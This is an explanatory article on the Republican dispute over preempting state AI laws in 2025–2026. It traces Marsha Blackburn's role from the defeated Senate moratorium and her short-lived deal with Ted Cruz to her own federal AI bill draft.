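# Marsha Blackburn and the Republican split between populist and tech-industry views of AI

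## The proposed ban on state AI laws and the two Republican camps, May to June 2025

In 2025 Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress but disagreed over who should regulate artificial intelligence. Some wanted Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, a proposal commonly called the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee became its most important Republican opponent. She negotiated a softer version, then withdrew from it and sponsored an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1. In August she announced that she would run for governor in 2026, and within six months of the vote she was proposing a federal law that would override some state AI laws.

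Blackburn was an ally of President Donald Trump and had argued for the tax and spending bill that carried the ban. Chow (2025), in *Marsha Blackburn*, a profile for Time magazine, attributed her interest in the ban to two of her core issues, children's safety online and the Nashville music industry. Each was the subject of a federal bill. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would give online platforms a duty of care towards minors, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The NO FAKES Act, which she led with the Democrat Chris Coons, would protect people against unauthorised digital replicas of their voice or likeness. Neither had become law by the summer of 2025, but Tennessee already had the ELVIS Act, a 2024 state law against unauthorised AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. The state legislature had passed it with no votes against.

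Republicans disagreed over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. Most of those who opposed the moratorium distrusted large technology companies, hence the label "populist camp". The "tech-aligned camp", a label for its position rather than its members' motives, wanted one light national rule in place of state laws.

### From a learning period to a ban

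The proposed ban began as a narrower idea. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, proposed a "learning period" for AI to Congress in his *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2024). *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium* (Lichfield, 2025) reprinted Thierer's original terms: no new general-purpose AI regulator, no new licensing schemes, no open-ended liability for algorithms, and no confusing state or local rules that interfere with a national market.

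Thierer pressed the idea again in April 2025, in his *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025) to a House working group. He preferred that Congress override state barriers outright, but he doubted it could agree on the contents of a federal framework. He therefore proposed a temporary halt to new AI mandates, both federal and state. The halt was meant to give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and lawmakers time to learn which problems needed a rule.

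At a hearing on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, asked witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that he was not sure what the phrase meant, but that one light-touch federal approach sounded great to him (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI*). Within a week, a House committee approved a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending package. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214 (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*).

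The House text went well beyond what Thierer had described. It would have barred states and localities from enforcing any law, existing or new, that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Congress and the federal agencies would have remained free to regulate or do nothing. Lichfield objected that Thierer's proposal concerned rules on the people who build AI, whereas most state laws govern how people use it. New Hampshire and Alabama had banned AI deepfakes in political campaigns, and Indiana and North Carolina had banned AI-generated revenge pornography. The House clause would have blocked nearly all laws of that sort.

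Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, defended the clause by citing its exceptions. A state could still enforce a law that treated AI the same way as other systems doing a comparable job, so general statutes on consumer protection, civil rights and defective products would have survived. They advised states to legislate without singling out AI. For example, a legislature worried about biased AI in lending could strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision-making in lending. That example fits poorly with the clause's text, because automated decision systems were one of the three things that states could not regulate. A law against discrimination by any lender, human or machine, would have been more likely to survive than either that law or one against a harm that only AI can do.

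### Cruz's version and the broadband money

The ban then faced a problem under the Senate's budget rules. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain fiscal bills by simple majority, without the sixty votes often needed to overcome a filibuster. Under the Byrd rule, such bills can't include provisions that have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. John Cornyn, Cruz's fellow senator from Texas, thought the House clause looked like a policy change and would probably fail.

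Cruz responded by making the ban a condition of federal funding, as The Texas Tribune explained. According to Roll Call (2025), his text of 5 June offered $500 million for AI infrastructure through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), the federal fund for extending internet access. States that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Elizabeth MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, approved this version on 21 June. Days later, she asked Cruz to rewrite it, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. She cleared it again on 27 June.

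Her doubts came amid a dispute over how much money was at stake. The government had already committed BEAD's $42.45 billion to the states, but most of them could not yet spend it. *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a one-page Senate Commerce Committee summary from Cruz's side, presented the pause as voluntary, binding only states that accepted some of the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied in the committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025) that the text held the full $42 billion hostage. According to another committee document, the Commerce Department could withdraw Utah's $317 million, then offer it back on the condition that the state accept the pause. If Utah refused, the money could go only to states that had agreed to the pause.

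In *The AI Moratorium*, the lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025) came closer to Cantwell's reading of the text but did not fully agree with it. In their view, a state that took any of the new money and then broke the condition, even by accident, could lose its entire broadband grant. A state that took none would face the moratorium only if the department first withdrew its old grant on some other ground, such as waste or poor performance, and then reissued the money on the new terms. In a follow-up memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), they wrote that a court would most likely, though not certainly, hold that the text applied to all $42.45 billion.

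By 30 June the gap had narrowed. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that Cruz's office still insisted that taking the money was voluntary, but accepted that a state which took it could have existing funds rescinded. So only the decision to apply was really voluntary. Bullock and Arnold added that AI companies could probably sue to block state laws themselves, as airlines had done under a similarly worded statute, in which case a lenient Commerce Secretary would have done little to protect the states.

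### The case for one national rule

The administration's most prominent voices on technology supported Cruz. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was strongly in favour of the ban, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws". Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee gathered endorsements from outside groups in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. These groups included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, manufacturers, retailers and technology trade associations, as well as two conservative groups with no special tie to the industry, the Club for Growth and Americans for Prosperity.

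This camp put competition with China first in nearly everything it wrote. It argued that whichever country leads in AI will shape the world's economy and security, that China is catching up, and that rules slowing American companies don't slow Chinese ones. Cruz often pointed to Europe as a warning, and Thierer cited Vice President JD Vance's view that regulation had ruined the technology sector there.

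The argument about cost had more data to support it. By Thierer's count, legislators across the country introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Many of these bills defined "artificial intelligence" differently. Google or Microsoft can pay lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules, but a start-up cannot, so a patchwork of state laws might entrench the large companies that populists dislike. This is a good argument, but the figures are for bills, not laws, and they give a ban on deepfake pornography the same weight as a compulsory safety audit.

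Supporters of the moratorium also appealed to the Constitution. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states, and AI companies sell the same product in all of them. If California regulates how a company trains its model, users in Ohio get the model that California allowed. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, said that AI "doesn't understand state borders", and his colleague Mike Rounds of South Dakota predicted a real mess if the states regulated it one by one. On this view, federalism was no objection to the moratorium, because the framers gave Congress the power to stop one state from governing the commerce of the other forty-nine.

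That establishes that Congress may act, but not whether it should remove state rules without replacing them. The precedents that Frazier and Thierer offered are mixed on this question. For medicines and medical devices, federal standards replaced state ones. Their internet examples are closer to the moratorium. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, Congress removed state barriers without creating a new regime, and an enormous industry followed. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) responded to the concern that Congress would never act. He argued that a moratorium would put more pressure on federal lawmakers to legislate, because they could no longer point to the states as proof that somebody was dealing with AI.

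### The case for leaving the states alone

The loudest opponents were outside Congress. Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide who later backed a federal AI law, gave the campaign airtime on his *War Room* podcast. Mike Davis, founder of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, urged the show's listeners to call their senators about an "AI amnesty", the populist camp's hostile name for preempting state laws without putting federal duties in their place. Davis also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral, according to *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), an Associated Press account published by Broadband Breakfast. In the Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri promised an amendment to remove the provision. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she would vote against the whole bill if it came back with the ban in it. This was a serious threat because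 the House had passed the bill by one vote.

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and including Bill Lee of Tennessee, shared Greene's complaint that the ban "destroys federalism". On 27 June 2025 they asked congressional leaders to remove it. They supported the rest of the bill and Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, but they would not accept losing laws they had already signed, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people, in exchange for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. They also objected to putting the ban deep in a budget bill without proper public debate. *State lawmakers blast proposed US moratorium on AI enforcement* (Swift and Whitford, 2025) reported that Republican legislators from six states went further and invoked the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does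 not give to the federal government.

Forty attorneys general had also opposed the ban in a bipartisan letter to Congress on 16 May. Insurance Journal (2025) noted Republican signatories from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia. Going by who held each office that month, 15 Republicans and 23 Democrats signed, along with the attorneys general of American Samoa and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, a Republican, was one of the letter's four leaders. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025), he drew the opposite lesson from the internet era to Thierer's. He argued that state and federal enforcement together had been "at best, barely enough" to protect consumers from Big Tech, and that Congress now proposed to remove the states from that work.

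Davis and much of the populist base were aggrieved about speech. They believed that social media companies had silenced conservatives during the pandemic and around elections, and they had pushed for laws in Florida and Texas to stop it. Davis told Bannon that the moratorium would give Big Tech "the green light to censor conservatives". That risk was real enough to litigate, but less certain than he made it sound. The House definition of an automated decision system included software that issues a classification or a recommendation, which could cover much of content moderation. But a law that applied equally to human moderators might have fallen under the exception for equal treatment.

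The camp's most concrete argument was about protecting children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, warned that her state would be unable to enforce new protections against AI-generated child pornography. Cruz's committee maintained that the Senate text spared state laws on child safety and on a person's likeness so long as they were "tech-neutral". But legislators had written many of these laws because AI had made the abuse easy, and the laws named AI, so they might not qualify.

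The two camps disagreed, at bottom, about what to do when nobody knows how AI will develop. Greene wrote that "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years, and thought it dangerous to stop states from regulating it for that long. Pluribus News reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology". Thierer also thought AI's future was uncertain, but concluded that governments should wait before writing rules. Which conclusion is better depends on whether a bad early law or a late one is harder to correct, a question neither camp spent much time on.

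### What the labels hide

Cantwell listed Anthropic, a leading AI developer, among the moratorium's opponents because of an op-ed against it, and other technology companies opposed it too. The Heritage Foundation, a prominent conservative think tank, also opposed the moratorium, while the Club for Growth supported it. Daniel Cochrane of Heritage said that everyone in the movement wanted to beat China and that they merely had "different prescriptions for doing so". Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to federal overreach and wanted states to be able to experiment, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. His reasons were libertarian and had little to do with Davis's. Vance said that he could "go both ways" because he did not want California's rules to govern AI but also did not want anyone stealing from country singers in Nashville.

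At a joint briefing with Cantwell on 18 June, Blackburn said that such a moratorium did not belong in a reconciliation bill and that states had to be free to protect their citizens (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation*, 2025). But she told Axios that she would work with Cruz so that states could fill the gap "until we have a national standard". Unlike Greene and the governors, she was defending the states' right to make these laws only until Congress made better ones, so she might be open to a deal.

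Cruz had good reason to make a deal. Most of the Senate's 47 Democrats were ready to strip the provision out, and four Republicans had come out firmly against it: Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. If every Democrat joined them, that made 51 votes, a bare majority. After a committee hearing on 25 June, Cruz called out to Blackburn, and the two went into a side room for about twenty minutes. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reports that when the outlet's reporter approached her afterwards, she said she didn't do hallway interviews and walked off.

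## Blackburn's deal with Ted Cruz, her withdrawal and the 99-1 vote, June to July 2025

A week before that conversation, at the briefing with Cantwell on 18 June, Blackburn had made clear that the ELVIS Act was the state law she most wanted to save. Much of what she said was about the act, which she compared to an early draft of her own NO FAKES bill. She said that artists live by their name, image and voice, and that ten years without state enforcement would give someone time to create "an entire virtual you", according to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025).

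At the same event, Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, said some of the state's older consumer laws probably fell within the ban's exceptions. But he expected large technology companies to argue that the state could not apply its laws to any product with an AI component. Twelve days later, a similar dispute over what an exception covered ended Blackburn's deal with Cruz.

### The two-year offer

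While she opposed the ban in public, Blackburn privately offered Cruz a shorter one. Axios, which saw the proposal, reported that the ban would have lasted two years instead of ten. The proposal exempted existing state AI laws, rules on civil torts (wrongs for which one person can sue another) and laws on children's online safety. Her spokesperson said she still opposed Cruz's provision and did not plan to offer her own version as an amendment.

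The offer would have exempted existing laws, including the ELVIS Act, which Tennessee had passed in 2024. No court would have had to decide anything more for the act to be protected. But the exemption would also have covered every AI law that California or Colorado already had. Cruz wanted to get rid of the patchwork of state laws, but the offer would have kept it and stopped states from adding much to it for two years. It would also have favoured states that had legislated early over those that had waited.

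Cruz did not answer Axios's request for comment. "The text as written does not impact in any way the Elvis Act," he said on 26 June, in Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*. The text would have stopped states from imposing substantive requirements on AI, including civil liability, except through generally applicable laws or where federal law imposed them. The ELVIS Act does create civil liability, so Cruz's assurance depended on treating it as a general law about likeness, even though it mentioned AI. That reading had some basis, because the act updated an older Tennessee law on the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity, although Nashville's musicians had wanted the update because of AI.

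Other Republicans were waiting to see whether Blackburn or Cruz was right. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina wanted uniform rules, but Blackburn had told him that the wording might "deny copyright protections", and he hoped that she and Cruz could resolve their disagreement. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said that she sided with states' rights "almost 100% of the time" but not on this question, and that she would probably keep supporting Cruz if he was right about the ELVIS Act.

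### The five-year deal and its burden clause

Blackburn and Cruz announced their compromise on Sunday 29 June. It cut the pause to five years and appeared to spare the laws she cared about. News From The States reported that she was "pleased" that Cruz had agreed to exclude laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

The Congressional Record (2025) contains the full text, as amendment 2602. The pause applied only to states that took some of the new $500 million, so Tennessee could have protected the ELVIS Act by declining the money. If Tennessee took the money, the act would have been exempt only if it met two conditions. First, it had to be a "generally applicable" law. The amendment's examples included laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Second, it had to address AI "without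 undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

The ELVIS Act had a good chance of passing the first test, since the list named its subject, but the second, the burden test, was a problem. Bullock and Arnold published an analysis that same night and concluded that the deal probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. They noted that a comma separated the list of examples from the burden test, which suggested that the test applied to every item and not just to the last, the common law, which judges build up case by case. It would also have been odd, they argued, to apply the test to the common law alone, because law that general is unlikely to burden AI in particular. The ELVIS Act, however, was aimed almost exclusively at AI systems and their outputs, and AI companies would bear nearly all of its effects.

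In a letter to Senate leaders on 30 June, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) made the same point about state laws in general. It argued that state laws written in response to algorithms and AI "burden AI systems by design". A law against AI voice cloning probably could not work without burdening the companies that sell it.

More neutral drafting might not have helped either. If Tennessee had banned all unauthorised imitations of a singer's voice, whether by software or by a human mimic, AI companies could still have argued that the burden fell mostly on them, because software can produce thousands of imitations in the time a mimic needs to record one. The amendment did not specify whether courts should judge a law by its wording or its effects. And because it joined "undue" and "disproportionate" with "or", a court might have found a burden justified and still struck down the law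 because the burden was disproportionate.

The coalition overstated its case when it told senators that states would have to prove that their laws imposed no such burden. The amendment did not assign the burden of proof. The difference might have been small in practice, because if companies could sue to block state laws, as Bullock and Arnold expected, attorneys general would have had to defend the exemptions in court, one law at a time.

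Supporters of the deal read the clause differently. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that general laws had been exempt all along and that the new examples only made this explicit. The think tank thought states were more likely to abuse the exemption, by regulating AI without calling it AI. That prediction may be fair, but it doesn't answer the point about the comma or explain how the ELVIS Act would have passed the second test. R Street also admitted that such drafting was "open to considerable interpretation".

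That uncertainty was a problem for Blackburn because a lawsuit could use up much of a five-year pause. It should have worried Cruz's side too. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expected the clause to produce a lot of litigation and perhaps a different kind of patchwork.

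Blackburn obtained a shorter ban than the original ten years partly by accepting a narrower exemption for generally applicable state laws. The earlier text had exempted these laws regardless of how much they burdened AI. Bullock and Arnold warned that general laws on data protection or facial recognition might lose their exemption under the deal. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, called the amendment "dangerously worse" because, it said, companies could now use the burden test even against long-standing common law.

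### Two accounts of the collapse

The populist camp attacked the deal immediately. Bannon and Davis told *War Room* listeners that tech lobbyists had put a "semi-truck sized" loophole in it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Cantwell called it "Section 230 on steroids", referring to the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

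On Monday night, less than 24 hours after making the deal, Blackburn withdrew from it. She thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". Her office told Axios (2025) that she now wanted the whole AI provision out of the bill. Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had already filed an amendment to remove it, which Blackburn then offered with Cantwell. Cruz had not given up, and said "The night is young", according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*.

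A few hours later, the two explained themselves on the Senate floor. Blackburn said there were "problems with the language" and that governors, state legislators, attorneys general and House members had expressed concern about it. Cruz said Trump had called the deal "terrific" and that it would have passed easily, but that "outside interests" had opposed it, and he listed China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, transgender groups and others on the left. He also told his colleagues that "your word is your currency".

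The burden clause was already in the text that Blackburn welcomed on Sunday, so it can't alone explain why she changed her mind on Monday. By then, the reaction to it had changed. According to Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the letter from the 130 organisations apparently prompted her reversal, and she walked away when Cruz refused to remove the clause. If that is right, the two senators' accounts are compatible, because outside groups brought down the deal, as Cruz said, by pointing out the flaw that Blackburn complained of.

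Cruz's list of culprits was selective, though. Weingarten's union signed the letter, but so did two conservative groups, the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for Arizona Policy, and Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator from Utah. Brown and O'Brien (2025) noted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Cruz left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed his provision.

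### How 99 senators came to agree

Cruz rose to speak at 4:04 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, during an all-night series of votes on amendments, and withdrew the deal. He then suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment, number 2814, which would only strike the section containing the moratorium. He proposed a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, saying that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn spoke for the amendment and asked for a roll call.

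The Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025) logged the result at 4:24 a.m. as 99 in favour and one against. Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed Trump's whole bill, cast the only vote against removing it. Shortly after noon the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Blackburn voting in favour and Vice President Vance breaking the tie.

Senators agreed about state AI laws far less than the 99-1 vote suggests. Days earlier, Lummis and Chuck Grassley of Iowa had leaned towards the moratorium. Grassley compared AI to agriculture, where he also disliked every state passing different rules. Todd Young of Indiana had seen a short moratorium as a way to force Congress to act. All three voted to strike it. Cruz had conceded by then, so a vote to keep the ban would only have put a senator on record against 17 Republican governors. Brett Guthrie, the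 Kentucky congressman who first proposed the ban in the House, made clear afterwards that the idea had not been abandoned.

The deal came close to surviving, which is a better measure of the moratorium's support than the 99-1 vote. If Blackburn had stuck to the deal, the 47 Democrats and the other three Republicans firmly against the moratorium would have had 50 votes, one too few to strike it. That gives some support to Cruz's claim that the deal would have passed, though perhaps not "easily". Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, another Republican, co-sponsored Blackburn's amendment, and her vote against the deal would have been enough to defeat it.

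### States first, then Congress

In her floor speech Blackburn said, "This body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology." Congress had not passed online privacy rules, the NO FAKES Act or the COPIED Act, another of her bills on AI and creative work. The states had passed laws to protect children and entertainers, and she didn't think Congress should stop them without offering protections of its own.

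In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, dated 7 July, Blackburn (2025) turned this complaint into an account of how federalism should work. She argued that states can respond quickly to a new problem and try different approaches, and that as the results come in, Congress can, "if necessary", make the best ones national standards. Until Congress passes "federally preemptive legislation" such as KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and a privacy law, she wrote, the states have "every right" to protect their residents.

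On this account, states are free to regulate AI only because Congress has failed to act. Blackburn did not object to federal preemption in principle, as someone would who believed that the Constitution reserved the subject to the states. Her own NO FAKES Act would "largely preempt" state laws in its field, according to the office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic co-sponsor. Nick Brown, Washington's Democratic attorney general, had taken much the same position at the June briefing, arguing that Congress could override state AI laws but shouldn't while it offered no protections of its own. So Blackburn could later propose a preemption bill without abandoning the principle she defended in July, provided the bill included adequate protections.

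But she named the bills she wanted without saying what would make any other federal law adequate. A weak federal law would end federal inaction as surely as a strong one, and a hurried law would cut short the state experiments that Congress was supposed to learn from. Zweifel-Keegan reported that her reversal had frustrated the leaders of both commerce committees, including Cruz, who chaired the Senate committee. He judged that it had also made KOSA and the NO FAKES Act, two of the bills she wanted, much less likely to move forward in that Congress.

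### "Kids, creators, and conservatives"

Blackburn's other argument was about corporate power. She said in her withdrawal statement that the provision could allow Big Tech to "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and repeated the phrase after the vote. She was accusing companies of profiting from children's attention and artists' work and of treating conservatives unfairly, and arguing that without state laws nobody would stop them.

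Blackburn's evidence against large tech companies was uneven. She cited the ELVIS Act to show how states protect creators, and Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images, including those of minors, to show how they protect children. She also cited a North Dakota law against stalking people with AI-powered robots and drones. These laws address real harms, but the wrongdoer is often an individual misusing a tool, not a large company. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, gave a more relevant example because it concerned a company's own product. She had sued the maker of a chatbot that she alleges pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, and she wrote that a moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity".

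Blackburn gave no example of a state law that protected conservatives. Davis had a specific complaint about censorship, but Blackburn did not spell it out in her speech or her article. Cruz's best answer was also on this point. He warned that Democratic states would use their regulations to "mandate woke AI", and California would be as free to regulate as Tennessee. A conservative who distrusted the politics of chatbots might have as much to fear from a Democratic legislature as from a technology company.

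The tech-aligned camp could make a similar reply to her account of federalism. Steve Daines of Montana said he believed strongly in federalism but also feared what California and New York might do. Blackburn's model depends on states trying different rules, and Congress would have little to compare if everyone ended up under the strictest large state's rules, as that camp feared. Mike Flood, a Republican congressman from Nebraska, compared the issue to privacy, where even insurers that answer to state regulators were asking for a federal standard.

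This objection is serious for state rules on how companies train and test their models, because a company can't easily train a separate model for each state. It is much weaker against the ELVIS Act, because Tennessee can make someone pay for selling a cloned voice without deciding how anyone in California designs a model. Blackburn took almost all her examples from laws like the ELVIS Act, where her case was strongest, and did not say what she would do about state rules on training and testing.

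The final moratorium would also have done little about the problem of large states. The 130 organisations expected many states with AI laws and healthy budgets to refuse their share of the $500 million, so California could have kept its rules while a poorer state gave up its own. Cantwell still believed that Lutnick could use the rest of their broadband money to force states to accept, in which case the pause might have restrained California too.

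## From blocking federal preemption to proposing it, November 2025 to March 2026

House Republican leaders tried again less than five months after the Senate vote. In mid-November 2025 Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, said they were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members who dislike one provision hesitate to vote against the whole bill. Trump backed the idea on 18 November, calling for one federal standard in the defence bill or a separate bill.

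Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill needed sixty votes in the Senate, so it needed some Democratic support, but most Democrats opposed overriding state laws without federal protections. Many Republicans also opposed the measure, including Hawley and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to object. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for the measure, and the final text, released days later, left it out.

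### Trump's executive order

The White House had meanwhile prepared a way to act without Congress. *Threading the needle*, by the law firm Reed Smith, notes that a draft executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" leaked in November. In the draft, the White House complained that state legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI bills. It criticised two laws in particular, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to guard against discrimination when AI helps decide matters such as hiring and lending. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

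Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't repeal a state law, and the law firm A&O Shearman pointed out in *Zooming in on AI* that this one did not itself preempt anything. Instead, it put pressure on the states. It required the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, for example on the ground that a law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce. That idea was already in the leaked draft described by the law firm Mintz (2025). The order also gave the Commerce Department ninety days to identify the most burdensome state laws. States with such laws could lose leftover money from BEAD, the broadband fund Cruz had tried to use in June, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.

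Trump also told Sacks and the White House science adviser to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. The recommendation could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. That exemption covered only the recommendation and did not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. At the signing, Sacks said the administration would not push back on child-safety laws, so for the time being their protection depended on his assurance.

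Days earlier, Sacks had grouped his answers to the populist camp's worries into "4 Cs": child safety, communities, creators and censorship. He said that general state laws protecting children would survive and that nobody would force a community to accept a data centre. He also said that courts were already settling how copyright applied to AI, and that the main threat of censorship came from Democratic states. In his view, then, these worries called for very little new federal law.

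His answer did not satisfy the people it was meant for. Bannon called the order unenforceable and accused "tech bros" of turning Trump's base against him. DeSantis objected that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation, though he accepted that Congress could. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, wanted states to keep their power to protect children and families. Hawley had spent the autumn sponsoring bills to impose federal duties on AI companies, and several of them soon became part of Blackburn's.

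### The "4 Cs" as legislation

Blackburn published a summary of her proposed law on 19 December, eight days after the signing. Its name, TRUMP AMERICA, is an acronym for a longer title that includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". She released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages on 18 March 2026 but had not formally introduced it as a bill. "The president asked me to take a shot at drafting this," she told a committee hearing that day, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). The White House did not directly address her proposal when Roll Call asked about it.

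She organised it around her own 4 Cs, with "conservatives" in place of "censorship". She proposed federal duties on matters where Sacks had offered reassurance, and many of these duties came from other senators' bills.

The draft included KOSA, which would require platforms to take reasonable care that features such as infinite scrolling do not cause listed harms to minors, including eating disorders and compulsive use. The December section-by-section summary and the March text, both published by the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn as *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, also contained a separate duty of care for AI. The summary applied this duty to AI developers generally and included regular risk assessments, while the March text limited it to chatbot developers and dropped the assessments. A developer would breach the duty by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm that its chatbot's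 design, development and operation had helped to cause.

The draft also included a Hawley bill that would ban minors from using AI companions and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, freezing existing accounts until users proved how old they were. A bill by the Democrat Dick Durbin, co-sponsored by Hawley, would let people harmed by an AI product sue its developer in federal court. A parent in Megan Garcia's position could win without proving that the developer was careless if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

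Blackburn went much further on Section 230 in March than in December. Under the December summary, platforms would have lost immunity if they purposely facilitated or solicited content that violated federal criminal law. The March draft would repeal all of Section 230 two years after enactment. That would expose every site that hosts users' posts to more lawsuits, whether or not it uses AI.

To protect creators, the NO FAKES Act would give each person a federal property right in their voice and likeness that lasts after death. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) put the maximum statutory damages at $750,000 for each work containing an unauthorised replica. Under the December summary, people could also sue companies that trained AI on their data, including their browsing history, location and biometrics, without explicit consent. The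 March draft dropped that general right but kept strong protection for copyrighted work by declaring that unauthorised training is not fair use, the exception in copyright law for some unlicensed copying. Copyright owners could also get subpoenas to find out whether a developer had used their work.

Two provisions gave the part of Blackburn's slogan about conservatives some legal content. The first would make companies providing "high-risk" AI systems pay for yearly independent audits. In the December version, the audits covered discrimination based on protected characteristics, including political affiliation. The March version covered only viewpoint and political affiliation, so a hiring system that disadvantaged women might pass. The second provision would let federal agencies buy only language models developed to be ideologically neutral.

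The provisions for communities would require public companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had left unfilled. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million. Under the December summary, data-centre operators would pay the full cost of their energy and water infrastructure. The March version relied on agreements with the Energy Secretary, and operators who refused to sign would lose federal incentives, according to the revised section-by-section summary from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*.

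Another Hawley measure, which Blackburn's office listed under communities, would require companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to let the Energy Department test it before release and to hand over the model itself on request. The department would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". Very little of this resembles the light national rule that Cruz and Sacks wanted.

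### Which state laws the draft would override

The December summary proposed federal rules on how the largest AI developers manage catastrophic risk and would have preempted state laws on the same subject, most obviously California's SB 53. The March draft dropped both the rules and the preemption, which was the most important change for the states. The testing programme that remained did not override state law.

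The other preemption clauses were narrow. The KOSA and liability titles would override state law only where it conflicted with them, and KOSA would let states give minors greater protection. The chatbot title would leave in place any state law at least as protective as the federal one. Repealing Section 230 would expand state power, because Section 230 blocks state claims that are inconsistent with it.

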